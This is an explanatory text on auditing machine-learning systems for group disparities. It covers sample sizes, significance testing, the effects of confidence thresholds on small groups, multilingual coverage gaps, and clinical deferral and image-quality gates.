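With real data, nobody knows every disparity that exists, so it's hard to tell how many an audit has missed. *KAISEN*, from July 2026, avoids this problem by using synthetic patients and planting disparities with known causes. It simulated 16 disease-prediction tasks, with 12,000 patients in each simulated cohort. One version inflated some measurements for a disadvantaged group without changing the true outcomes, so that the model would misjudge the group's risk. Another flipped about 40% of the recorded outcomes for uninsured patients to imitate poor record-keeping. A control version had no planted disparity.

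One part of the audit tests whether a gap comes from the model or from bad labels. The auditor changes the measurements they suspect and checks how far the predictions move. When there was at most one cause and the auditor had picked the right measurements, the audit was correct in all 144 runs.

The researchers then violated each of those conditions. When both causes were present, the audit could report only one, so it identified the model in 21 of 48 runs and the labels in 27. When the wrong measurements were selected, it never identified the model, even though the model was the cause in all 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. The output didn't indicate that the auditor had checked the wrong measurements.

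Small groups can also produce a misleading clean result. The average gap in error rates between age groups was 11 points, but the audit didn't find it statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group contained only about 30 patients who had the disease. *KAISEN* estimates the smallest gap that an audit of this size could reliably detect as

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.33, or 33 points

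The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and the 0.3 is an assumed underlying rate. The formula is only a rough guide, and some gaps smaller than the estimated limit were still significant. But it shows why "no significant difference between age groups" was such weak evidence here. *KAISEN* recommends printing the smallest detectable gap next to each result, along with the measurements the auditor checked.

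*KAISEN* also tested an alarm for gaps that widen over time. At its main setting, the alarm caught 40 of 48 planted changes. The study used three random seeds to generate three sets of patients for each disease. Seven of the eight missed changes came from one seed, and all 27 false alarms came from another. An alarm tuned on one population may therefore work badly on another. All of this data is synthetic, so it shows how audits can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they fail in hospitals.

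### How many cases a group needs

To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Estimating an accuracy near 80% with a margin of 5 points takes 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 cases. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, the auditor would need to sample about 24,600 cases at random to get that many. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many.

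An audit that samples too few cases from a small group can approve a system that is failing that group. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) gives an example in which 1% of cases belong to a group with a 15% failure rate and the rest have a 2% failure rate. The audit approves the system if it shows that the overall failure rate is below 5%. An audit of 400 random cases, about four of them from the small group, approves the system 85% of the time. Increasing the sample to 1,600 makes approval almost certain, because the overall failure rate is only 2.13%. If the small group's failure rate were acceptable, the auditor would need 312 cases from that group to have a good chance of confirming that the rate was below 5%. Collecting those 312 cases by random sampling would take about 31,200 cases in total.

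Finding no failures in a small group is also weak evidence of safety. If the true failure rate is u, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

| Cases with no failures | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
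| 300 | 1.0% |

The first row is a realistic one, since a study of clinical AI agents had only two high-risk test cases.

The Wald interval, the usual textbook choice, is unreliable in small groups. If a model gets 10 out of 10 cases right, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, although a true accuracy of 75% is compatible with that result. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that Wald intervals miss the true value too often in very small groups. Exact and Wilson intervals are safer for accuracy.

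*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose a filter blocks half of all requests, including all four from one group. That would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, so even the worst possible outcome for the group would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

#### Oversampling

Auditors can avoid collecting 24,600 cases by sampling more heavily from the rare group. Suppose they take 250 cases from a group that makes up 1% of traffic and 750 from everyone else, and accuracy is 70% in the small group and 90.3% elsewhere. Those two figures need no correction, but the plain average of the sample is about 85.2%, which is too low because the small group supplies a quarter of the cases. To correct the average, auditors weight each case by its group's share of traffic divided by its share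 of the sample, which gives 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04 for the small group and 0.99 ÷ 0.75 = 1.32 for the rest. The weighted average is 90.1%, which is the true overall accuracy.

Collecting extra cases from a group only works if the auditor can tell who is in the group before paying for expert review, which isn't possible for a hidden subset. The extra cases also have to resemble the group's ordinary cases. If they all come from a specialist hospital, the patients may be sicker than usual, and weighting by group size won't correct for that.

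### Testing a change in paired results

Running the same cases with the wrapper off and on is a much more sensitive test than comparing two separate samples. In the earlier example, accuracy in a rare group of 200 cases fell from 80% to 73%. If these figures came from two separate samples of 200, the p-value would be about 0.10, and many auditors would dismiss the drop as chance.

McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting only the cases whose result changed between the two runs. If the wrapper made no real difference to accuracy, a changed case would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

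If the fallback in the example spoiled 24 correct answers and repaired 10 wrong ones, the exact p-value is about 0.024. If it spoiled 14 and repaired none, the p-value is about 0.0001. The 95% interval for the loss in accuracy is roughly 1 to 13 percentage points in the first case and 3 to 11 in the second. Both results are evidence of real harm, but the auditor would be much surer of its size in the second case.

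The test assumes that the cases are independent, but images of the same patient aren't. The public collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used to study pneumothorax has 112,120 X-rays from only 30,805 patients. An auditor can use one image per patient or a method that resamples whole patients.

### Checking many groups

If an auditor tests 20 groups at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the wrapper harms nobody. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. With 20 groups, a result would need a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant. The stricter cutoff keeps false alarms rare but makes real harm to small groups harder to detect.

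The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and aims to limit the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with q/L, the second with 2q/L and so on, where L is the number of tests and q is the share of false alarms they will accept. They find the last p-value that meets its limit, then flag that group and all those before it. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.035, 0.20 and 0.60, and q is 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method flags the first two groups. Bonferroni would flag only the first. For groups that overlap in complicated ways, *SubROC* (2025) uses a stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, which works however the tests are related.

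Correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide a problem that the auditor had good reason to expect. A sensible compromise is to name a few high-risk groups before seeing any results, correct only for those, and treat results for other groups as exploratory.

#### Searching and testing on the same data

An algorithm that searches thousands of possible groups will nearly always find one whose results look terrible. If the auditor then measures the harm to that group on the same cases, the estimate will usually be too large, because chance, as well as any real problem, made the group stand out.

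In *Measurement Under Selection*, for example, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested whether 34 properties of questions and long documents were associated with a language model's errors in answering questions about those documents. A high density of names was associated with an error rate 36 points lower, with a p-value of 0.008 before correction for multiple testing and 0.28 after. On examples that the researchers had held back, the difference shrank to 5 points.

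The standard precaution is to search for groups in one part of the data and test them in another. The test also needs a fair comparison, such as the one in *SubROC*, which compares each group it finds with 1,000 random sets of cases of the same size and with the same mix of positive and negative cases. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) recommends checking whether the pattern holds when the smallest groups are left out.

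Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each step. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues with 150 or 160 examples, their procedure confirmed a real 10-point difference less than 4% of the time. *Chiseling* (2025) describes a method that uses the data more efficiently. It starts with everyone and gradually shrinks the group, using only the cases already removed to decide what to cut next. The remaining cases haven't influenced the choice, so the auditor can still use them for a valid test. If there are too few cases even for that, the auditor can report a suspected problem in the group and collect new cases from it.

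## Testing whether a confidence threshold helps each group

A confidence threshold, a kind of wrapper researchers call selective classification, is one of the easiest to audit. An auditor who has the model's answer, its confidence and the correct label for each case can calculate, without running the model again, how any threshold would have affected any group.

### From confidence scores to a curve

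The system shows an answer only if its confidence reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases answered, and usually makes the remaining answers more accurate overall. An accuracy-coverage curve plots selective accuracy, the accuracy on answered cases, at each level of coverage, starting from full coverage.

Raising the confidence threshold can lower a group's accuracy as well as raise it. Suppose a model answers five cases from one group. It is wrong with a confidence of 0.95, right at 0.90, 0.75 and 0.65, and wrong at 0.55. At full coverage, its accuracy is 60%. A threshold of 0.6 removes the wrong answer at 0.55 and raises accuracy to 75%. A threshold of 0.8 leaves only the wrong answer at 0.95 and the right answer at 0.90, so accuracy drops to 50%.

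Jones and colleagues analyse these curves using the margin, which combines confidence and correctness in one number. The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it's wrong. For a question with two possible answers, they convert the probability p that the model gives its chosen answer into a confidence of

ĉ = ½ log(p ÷ (1 − p))

This is 0 when p is 50% and about 1 when p is 88%, so a wrong answer to which the model gave a probability of 88% has a margin of about −1.

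With a threshold of τ, the system shows a right answer if the margin is τ or higher and a wrong answer if the margin is −τ or lower. It abstains on everything in between. If F(x) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of x or less, the group's selective accuracy is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) ÷ (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

An auditor can draw the group's curve from its margins alone. A histogram of the margins will show the main danger, a long left tail of confident mistakes that only a very high threshold would remove. It also follows from the formula that a threshold raises a group's selective accuracy if it keeps a larger share of the group's right answers than of its wrong ones.

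### Results on five datasets

Jones and colleagues chose five datasets on which models tend to learn a shortcut. Each has a spurious attribute, which usually goes with the correct label but isn't a reliable guide to it. For example, a model can do well at diagnosing fluid around the lungs from X-rays by detecting a chest drain instead of the fluid. To make models more likely to learn this shortcut, the researchers selected training images so that the presence of a support device, such as a chest drain, matched the diagnosis in 90% of them.

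Each group is one combination of label and attribute, so the cases where the shortcut works are in different groups from those where it fails. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Usual worst group | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Decide whether a person in a photo is blond | Gender | Blond men | Fell |
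| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Land or water background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Find fluid around the lungs on X-rays | Support device | Patients with fluid but no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Identify toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words | Neutral pairs with negation words | Rose slowly |

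Overall accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. The worst groups were often tiny, so they had little effect on overall accuracy. Blond men appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos in CelebA, and waterbirds on land appeared in 56 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds.

On CelebA, the more confident the model was about a photo in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On the three datasets with mixed results, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others. According to Stanford AI Lab, the gains on these datasets stayed within 10 points until coverage was so low that the estimates became noisy.

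A confidence threshold can help every group and still widen the gap between two of them, as it did on MultiNLI. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. The threshold cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next-worst.

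The researchers tested two ways of measuring confidence. Softmax response uses the probability the model gives its chosen answer. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and assigns higher confidence when the answer's probability varies less between runs. The two methods produced similar patterns, though Monte Carlo dropout did slightly worse and produced a larger drop for the worst group on Waterbirds.

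### Why accuracy at full coverage matters

For many common shapes of margin distribution, abstaining helps a group if the model's accuracy on that group is above 50% and hurts it if accuracy is below 50%.

The formal result applies to symmetric distributions that are left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of F never curves upwards to the left of the mean. Normal distributions have this property, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance. Jones and colleagues proved that if a group's margins have such a distribution:

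- A(τ) never falls as τ rises if A(0) is at least 1/2
- A(τ) never rises as τ rises if A(0) is below 1/2

To see why, consider what happens when the threshold rises slightly. If f is the density of the margins, the system loses wrong answers in proportion to f(−τ) and right answers in proportion to f(τ). Selective accuracy rises if it loses a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones:

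f(−τ) ÷ F(−τ) > f(τ) ÷ (1 − F(τ))

If the model is usually right about a group, the centre of the distribution is above zero and the wrong answers are in its left tail. There are rapidly fewer wrong answers as confidence rises, so a higher threshold removes a large fraction of them. If the model is usually wrong about a group, the right answers are in the tail, and raising the threshold removes them faster than the wrong ones.

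Accuracy below 50% on some groups is common, even in a model good enough to use, when the groups depend on the label. For a group made up only of sick patients, accuracy is the same as sensitivity. If a model misses most cases of a disease among young women, its accuracy on young women with the disease is below 50%, even if its overall accuracy is 95%.

The result fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. But a threshold doesn't always help groups that start above 50%. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups did, and their accuracy rose at first and then fell. The theorem didn't apply to them because their margins had a longer tail on the left and so weren't symmetric. An auditor can treat accuracy below 50% as a strong warning, but still needs to plot the curve for groups above it.

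### An example with normal margins

Suppose margins are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each of two groups. The majority group has 95% of the cases and a mean margin of 1.5, and the small group has the other 5% and a mean margin of −0.2.

At a threshold of 1, the system shows a right answer for 11.5% of the small group's cases (margins of 1 or higher) and a wrong answer for 21.2% (margins of −1 or lower). The group's selective accuracy is 11.5 ÷ (11.5 + 21.2), or 35%. The other figures are calculated the same way.

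| Threshold | Overall coverage | Overall selective accuracy | Majority's selective accuracy | Small group's coverage | Small group's selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 100% | 42.1% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 62% | 38.8% |
| 1 | 68% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 33% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 30% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 5% | 27.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases overall selective accuracy from about 91% to 98% but lowers the small group's from 42% to 35%. At a threshold of 1, the small group accounts for 2.4% of the answers shown but 64% of the wrong ones.

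The last row would be hard to check with real data. If the auditor had 200 cases from the small group, the model would answer only about 10 of them at a threshold of 2.

### Comparing a threshold with a group-agnostic reference

The worst group has more than its share of the mistakes, so a threshold that removed mistakes without favouring any group would improve that group faster than the others. Jones and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark called the group-agnostic reference.

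The auditor counts how many right and wrong answers the threshold keeps across all groups. They then build a reference by picking the same number of right answers at random from all the right answers the model gave at full coverage, and doing the same for wrong answers. The reference has the same overall selective accuracy and coverage as the real threshold, but it chooses which answers to withhold without regard to group. It can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which answers are right.

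The expected result doesn't require any random sampling. If a is a group's accuracy at full coverage, R is the share of all right answers that the threshold keeps and W is the share of all wrong answers it keeps, the reference accuracy for the group is

aR ÷ (aR + (1 − a)W)

In the example with normal margins, a threshold of 1 keeps 73% of all right answers and 18% of all wrong ones. The small group starts at 42%, so its reference accuracy is

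0.42 × 0.73 ÷ (0.42 × 0.73 + 0.58 × 0.18) ≈ 75%

The threshold works well overall, but within this group it keeps a larger share of the wrong answers (37%) than of the right ones (27%), so the group's real selective accuracy is 35%.

On all five datasets, the worst group did substantially worse than its reference, even on MultiNLI, where the group's accuracy rose. Comparing a group with its reference can therefore reveal a problem that an auditor would miss by checking only whether the group improved.

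#### Why classifiers usually fall short

As the threshold rises from zero, the system first withholds the answers with margins closest to zero. For the worst group to keep up with the reference, enough of its cases must be among them. Jones and colleagues proved a necessary condition for worst groups that start above 50%. Write f_w(0) and f_o(0) for the densities at a margin of zero in the worst group and among everyone else, and a_w and a_o for their accuracies at full coverage. The condition is

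f_o(0) ÷ f_w(0) ≤ (1 − a_o) ÷ (1 − a_w)

Suppose the model is right on 60% of the worst group and 90% of everyone else. The worst group's error rate is four times as high, so its margin density at zero must also be at least four times as high to meet the condition. If both groups' margins are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the worst group's density at zero is only about 2.2 times as high. The condition gets harder to meet as the difference in error rates grows.

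The researchers also proved that if the two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and one is shifted left, the worst group can't beat the reference at any threshold. The margins in CheXpert-device roughly fit this description. In simulations with normal margins, the worst group usually didn't beat the reference, and when it did, it was mainly because its margins were less spread out than everyone else's.

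### Starting with a more equal model

If large accuracy gaps at full coverage are the problem, reducing them first should make the threshold work better. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are, averaged over all training examples. Group DRO averages the loss within each group and minimises the largest average.

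The resulting models' accuracy differed much less across groups, and the same kind of confidence threshold now improved accuracy on the worst group in every dataset. That accuracy improved at about the same rate as in the group-agnostic reference, falling slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

A few of the other groups were exceptions. Accuracy dropped in two MultiNLI groups when overall coverage reached about 20%, but by then the model was answering less than 1% of the cases in those groups. The researchers checked 20 of the most confident examples from the two groups and found that 17 were mislabeled, so the model may have been right about many of them.

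Equal accuracy across groups may not be enough, because the effect of a threshold depends on each group's whole distribution of margins. Group DRO also made those distributions more similar, although its training objective didn't require that. The method doesn't need group labels once the model is in use, but for training, developers have to know which groups matter and label the group of every example. It is therefore a poor fit for hidden subgroups that an audit might discover only after training.

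### What selective accuracy leaves out

Jones and colleagues studied only selective accuracy and left the downsides of abstaining and the fairness of unequal coverage to future work. Both can change whether a threshold is worth using.

At a threshold of 1 in the normal-margin example, the system abstains on 67% of the small group and 30% of the majority. The base model would have been right on 45% of the small group's withheld cases and 80% of the majority's. If a doctor handles these cases and is right 80% of the time for both groups, the small group's end-to-end accuracy rises from 42% to 65%, while the majority's stays at 93%.

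This is almost the opposite of the pattern in selective accuracy. The small group gains the most because the model did so badly on that group's cases that sending them to a doctor is a big improvement. If the doctor were right on only 40% of the small group's withheld cases, the group's end-to-end accuracy would fall to 38%.

The fall in selective accuracy still matters to anyone who reads the remaining answers. A doctor who assumes that every answer above the threshold is 98% reliable would be badly misled about the small group, whose answers are wrong 65% of the time. Patients in the small group are also more than twice as likely to have to wait for a doctor.

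A confidence threshold may be especially likely to withhold answers from small groups. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), O'Neill and Costello argue that models have less evidence about these groups and so tend to be less confident. In Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, 37% of non-white people belonged to sets of 25 or fewer people with identical recorded traits, compared with 9% of white people. These figures show whose data is sparse, but they don't measure how often a threshold would withhold answers.

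Unequal coverage can also be deliberate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to avoid serving certain people. This is another reason to publish interception rates for each group.

### Newer tests on image models

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, repeated part of this work with OpenAI CLIP, LAION CLIP and SigLIP, three models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. They used the models without further training. Their main confidence score was the gap between the scores of the top two answers. With only two classes, as in Waterbirds, this gap ranks images in the same order as the highest softmax probability.

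They tested the models on Waterbirds in two ways. The models first chose between the words "waterbird" and "landbird", and in a separate test compared each image with the names of 200 species. The second method worked much better. The researchers also used NICO++, a collection of photos of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. The table shows the highest error rate in any group at three target levels of coverage.

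| Test | Model | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two class names | OpenAI CLIP | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Waterbirds, two class names | LAION CLIP | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| Waterbirds, two class names | SigLIP | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Waterbirds, species names | OpenAI CLIP | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| Waterbirds, species names | LAION CLIP | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
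| Waterbirds, species names | SigLIP | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| NICO++ | OpenAI CLIP | 18.0% | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| NICO++ | LAION CLIP | 14.9% | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| NICO++ | SigLIP | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

The results match the 50% rule. Abstaining raised the highest error rate in the three tests where it was already above 50% and lowered it in the other six. But the rule depends on how confidence is scored. When Sahoo and colleagues used the top answer's raw score and ignored the runner-up, the highest error rate fell slightly even in two tests where it was above 50%.

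At 80% coverage, the worst group did clearly worse than its group-agnostic reference in five of the six Waterbirds tests. With OpenAI CLIP and species names, for example, its error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference. On NICO++, however, no context did clearly worse than its reference.

#### Unequal coverage and the choice of score

The choice of score also affected which groups got answers. With species names and a target of 80% coverage, coverage for the least-answered Waterbirds group was 13 to 22 points below the overall rate. Using the top score alone cut this gap to 4 to 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, the same switch raised the highest error rate in any context by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for OpenAI CLIP it didn't make coverage more equal.

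Part of the reason seems to be that a bird on its usual background gives the model two clues to the same answer, which puts the top answer further ahead. To test this, the researchers pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed that lead 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as switching to another background of the same type.

Mixing random numbers into a confidence score also makes coverage more equal, because it makes abstention more random. Sahoo and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a new score does better than the old one with added noise. For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, the top score alone failed this check. An auditor can use the same test when a developer claims a new score is fairer. The groups in this study were backgrounds and contexts, so the results don't show how the scores would treat groups of people.

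### Evidence from language models

A confidence threshold can accept far fewer answers for some groups than for others, even when the accepted answers are accurate for every group. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested decision interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. These interfaces give a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question, and the task was to identify what a user wanted a voice assistant to do. The researchers sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages and set a threshold of 0.9, below which a person would take over.

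In one example, a user asked for the time. OpenAI's model, gpt-6-luna, chose the right option in all three languages, with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Only the English request passed the confidence threshold. Across all 1,000 requests, 59% passed in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

The error rate among answered requests was at most 8.2% in any language on any of the three interfaces, so an audit of selective accuracy would have found little wrong. The harm was in correct answers that the system withheld. An auditor can calculate their share of all requests as

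accuracy − coverage × selective accuracy

For gpt-6-luna, this was 32% in Swahili and 22% in English.

Lower accuracy in other languages explains only part of the difference. Even among requests that a model got right in both languages, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Poor translation from English can't fully explain the difference either. When native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and people translated them into English, the English versions still passed 25 to 33 percentage points more often.

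Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, aiming for a 5% error rate among answered requests, but English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages. A smaller classifier trained on examples in all the languages had a gap of 1.8 points among requests it got right in both languages being compared, though it made more errors.

But accuracy among answered cases doesn't always stay high. In a separate test of whether one sentence followed from another, the error rate among answered cases reached 29% in Urdu.

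#### When confidence doesn't separate right from wrong

A new threshold can't help much if a model is about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 multiple-choice exam questions translated into each language. For seven open models, the AUC for ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

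Grimbly then measured what share of African-language questions a model could answer without exceeding its own error rate in English. The average was 7.6%, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. Recalibrating the confidence scores made them more realistic but didn't raise this share, because it left the answers in the same order of confidence. An auditor should therefore be sceptical if a developer offers recalibration within a group as a fix for that group's low coverage.

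It's less clear whether language itself was the problem. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, the difference in ranking almost disappeared, because confidence was a poor guide to those English questions too. When the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the difference remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. The models' confidence may be less reliable in these languages, or the questions may be harder for them. Either way, a speaker of one of these languages would get far fewer usable answers at the same error rate.

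A threshold can also become unreliable when the mix of easy and hard cases changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold meant to keep errors below 10% broke that limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions shifted. An auditor should therefore recalculate each group's curve when the mix changes, even if the model and threshold stay the same.

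## Checking clinical models that hand uncertain cases to clinicians

Many clinical wrappers hand uncertain cases to a clinician, who decides without the model's help. An auditor has to check which patients the wrapper leaves with the model and what happens to those it hands over. Most studies measure only one of these.

### Rare conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López and colleagues studied which patients a threshold leaves with the model. They trained models to predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from one US hospital. Among the training patients, 45% had the most common condition, fluid and electrolyte disorders, and 6% had the rarest, a category of upper respiratory disease. One model used health records, another used chest X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two.

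The wrapper measures uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives a patient a probability p of having a condition, the entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The system withholds the prediction if the entropy is above a threshold.

The researchers compared ordinary AUC, calculated on all patients, with selective AUC, which covers only the patients the model answers for and is summarised over a range of thresholds. On average, selective AUC was lower for all five models, although it should be higher if the wrapper removed the cases that are hardest for the model to rank.

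| Model | AUC, all patients | Selective AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Health records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| Chest X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 |

The averages don't show how sharply results differed between common and rare conditions. With MedFuse, selective AUC was higher than ordinary AUC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients, and lower for 15 of the other 16. The biggest drop was for acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes and affected 8% of patients. Its AUC fell from 0.856 for all patients to 0.560, not much better than chance, for those the model answered for. DrFuse and MeTra had similar drops. The selective figures varied a lot between training runs, by about ±0.18 for cerebrovascular disease, but the pattern across conditions is hard to dismiss as noise.

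#### Is poor calibration to blame?

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the drop to miscalibration. MedFuse's calibration error averaged 2% over all patients but 49% over patients who had the condition being predicted (the "positive class"). Conditions with a higher positive-class error also tended to have a lower selective AUC. The researchers concluded that the models were badly overconfident about rare conditions.

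That conclusion depends on the definition of the positive class, and the paper gives two. One formula groups patients by the model's prediction, so it measures how often the model is right when it predicts that someone has the condition. The formula for the reported figures groups patients by their true label instead. Everyone in the positive class then has the condition, and the error is roughly 100% minus the average probability the model gave them of having it. This error would reach zero only if the model gave every patient with the condition a probability of 100%.

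Heart attacks show how misleading the second definition can be. MedFuse had a positive-class error of 87% for them, which means that it gave patients who'd had a heart attack an average probability of about 13.1%. It gave everyone else about 8.1%. Since 8.6% of the training patients had the condition, the average over all patients is about

0.086 × 13.1% + 0.914 × 8.1% ≈ 8.5%

The model wasn't very good at identifying who had had a heart attack, but its average predicted risk was almost exactly the true rate.

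Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large positive-class error and a steep drop in selective AUC. In the following invented example with 1,000 patients, the predicted risks are exactly right and the model answers for 80% of patients.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | Model |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | Clinician |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | Clinician |

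The positive-class error is 68%, although the model is perfectly calibrated. The AUC across all patients is 0.84. But the model predicts the same risk for each of the 800 patients it answers for, so it can't rank them, and the selective AUC is 0.5.

The wrapper's behavior in this example is quite sensible. It sends 60 of the 76 sick patients to a clinician, and 98% of the answers it lets through are right, compared with 93% for the base model. With a cutoff of 50%, the base model would have identified 30 of those 60 patients, so using the wrapper finds more sick people as long as the clinician identifies more than 30 of them. The other 16 sick patients get a false "no", as they would have without the wrapper.

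Selective AUC drops because, under entropy, a prediction of 2% risk counts as nearly certain and a prediction of 20% risk counts as uncertain. When a condition is rare, the model therefore hands nearly all the patients with a worrying risk to the clinician. When a condition is common, predicted risks lie on both sides of 50%, so the model can keep clear positives as well as clear negatives.

#### What upweighting changed

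The researchers also tried loss upweighting, which raises predicted risks by making errors on rare positive cases count more during training. With MedFuse, average selective AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.764, and selective AUC for acute cerebrovascular disease rose from 0.560 to 0.872. But it fell for two common conditions, from 0.804 to 0.756 for acute kidney failure and from 0.727 to 0.650 for irregular heart rhythms. The researchers describe the gains across the three combined models as small on average and rarely statistically significant.

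Upweighting raised MedFuse's overall calibration error from 2.1% to 4.9%, which is evidence against poor calibration as the cause of the original drop. More likely, higher predicted risks let the threshold keep some probable positives along with the negatives. Temperature scaling, a standard way to recalibrate a model, left average selective AUC at 0.705 because it doesn't change how patients rank by uncertainty.

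The correlation between positive-class error and selective AUC is also inconclusive, because rare conditions tend to have high positive-class error and low selective AUC for the same reason. The drop in selective AUC still means that, once the threshold is applied, the remaining predictions for rare conditions are a poor guide to which patients are at higher risk. The study doesn't show whether patients would be worse off, because it had no clinicians to take over the withheld cases.

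For each condition, an auditor would learn more from two figures than from selective AUC, which summarises many thresholds, including extreme ones that no hospital would choose. At the threshold the hospital plans to use, the auditor can measure the share of patients with the condition whom the wrapper hands to clinicians and count how many of the rest the model misses.

### Image-quality gates

Some wrappers intercept cases whose images are too poor to read. The best evidence on these wrappers comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness.

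Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested a commercial system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff photographed the patients' eyes without drops to widen the pupils. They couldn't get a full set of images from 10.5% of patients, and the system rejected the images of another 26.1%, so only 63.4% got a result.

Patients who got a diagnosis were 46 years old on average, compared with 61 for those whose images the system rejected and 64 for those whose images staff couldn't take. Cataracts and small pupils were major obstacles to getting a result. Among patients whose smaller pupil was under 3 mm wide, only 32% got one.

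Some of the people who most needed screening were the hardest to photograph. Staff couldn't get a full set of images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. The figure was 32% for severe disease in the right eye, though that result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers analyzed each factor separately, so they can't say how much of this was due to age. They also didn't record ethnicity.

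#### Who gets rejected

The groups most affected differ by setting. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covers 53,998 American Indian and Alaska Native patients in a telemedicine programme without an AI gate. *Retinograd-AI* describes an automated gate for images of inherited retinal diseases. The news site MDedge reported on a comparison of primary care with specialty clinics.

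| Setting | Higher share of unusable images | Lower share of unusable images |
|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine programme | 32% at age 70 or over | 7% under age 50 |
| Gate for inherited diseases, by age | 61% under age 15 | 18% at ages 30 to 50 |
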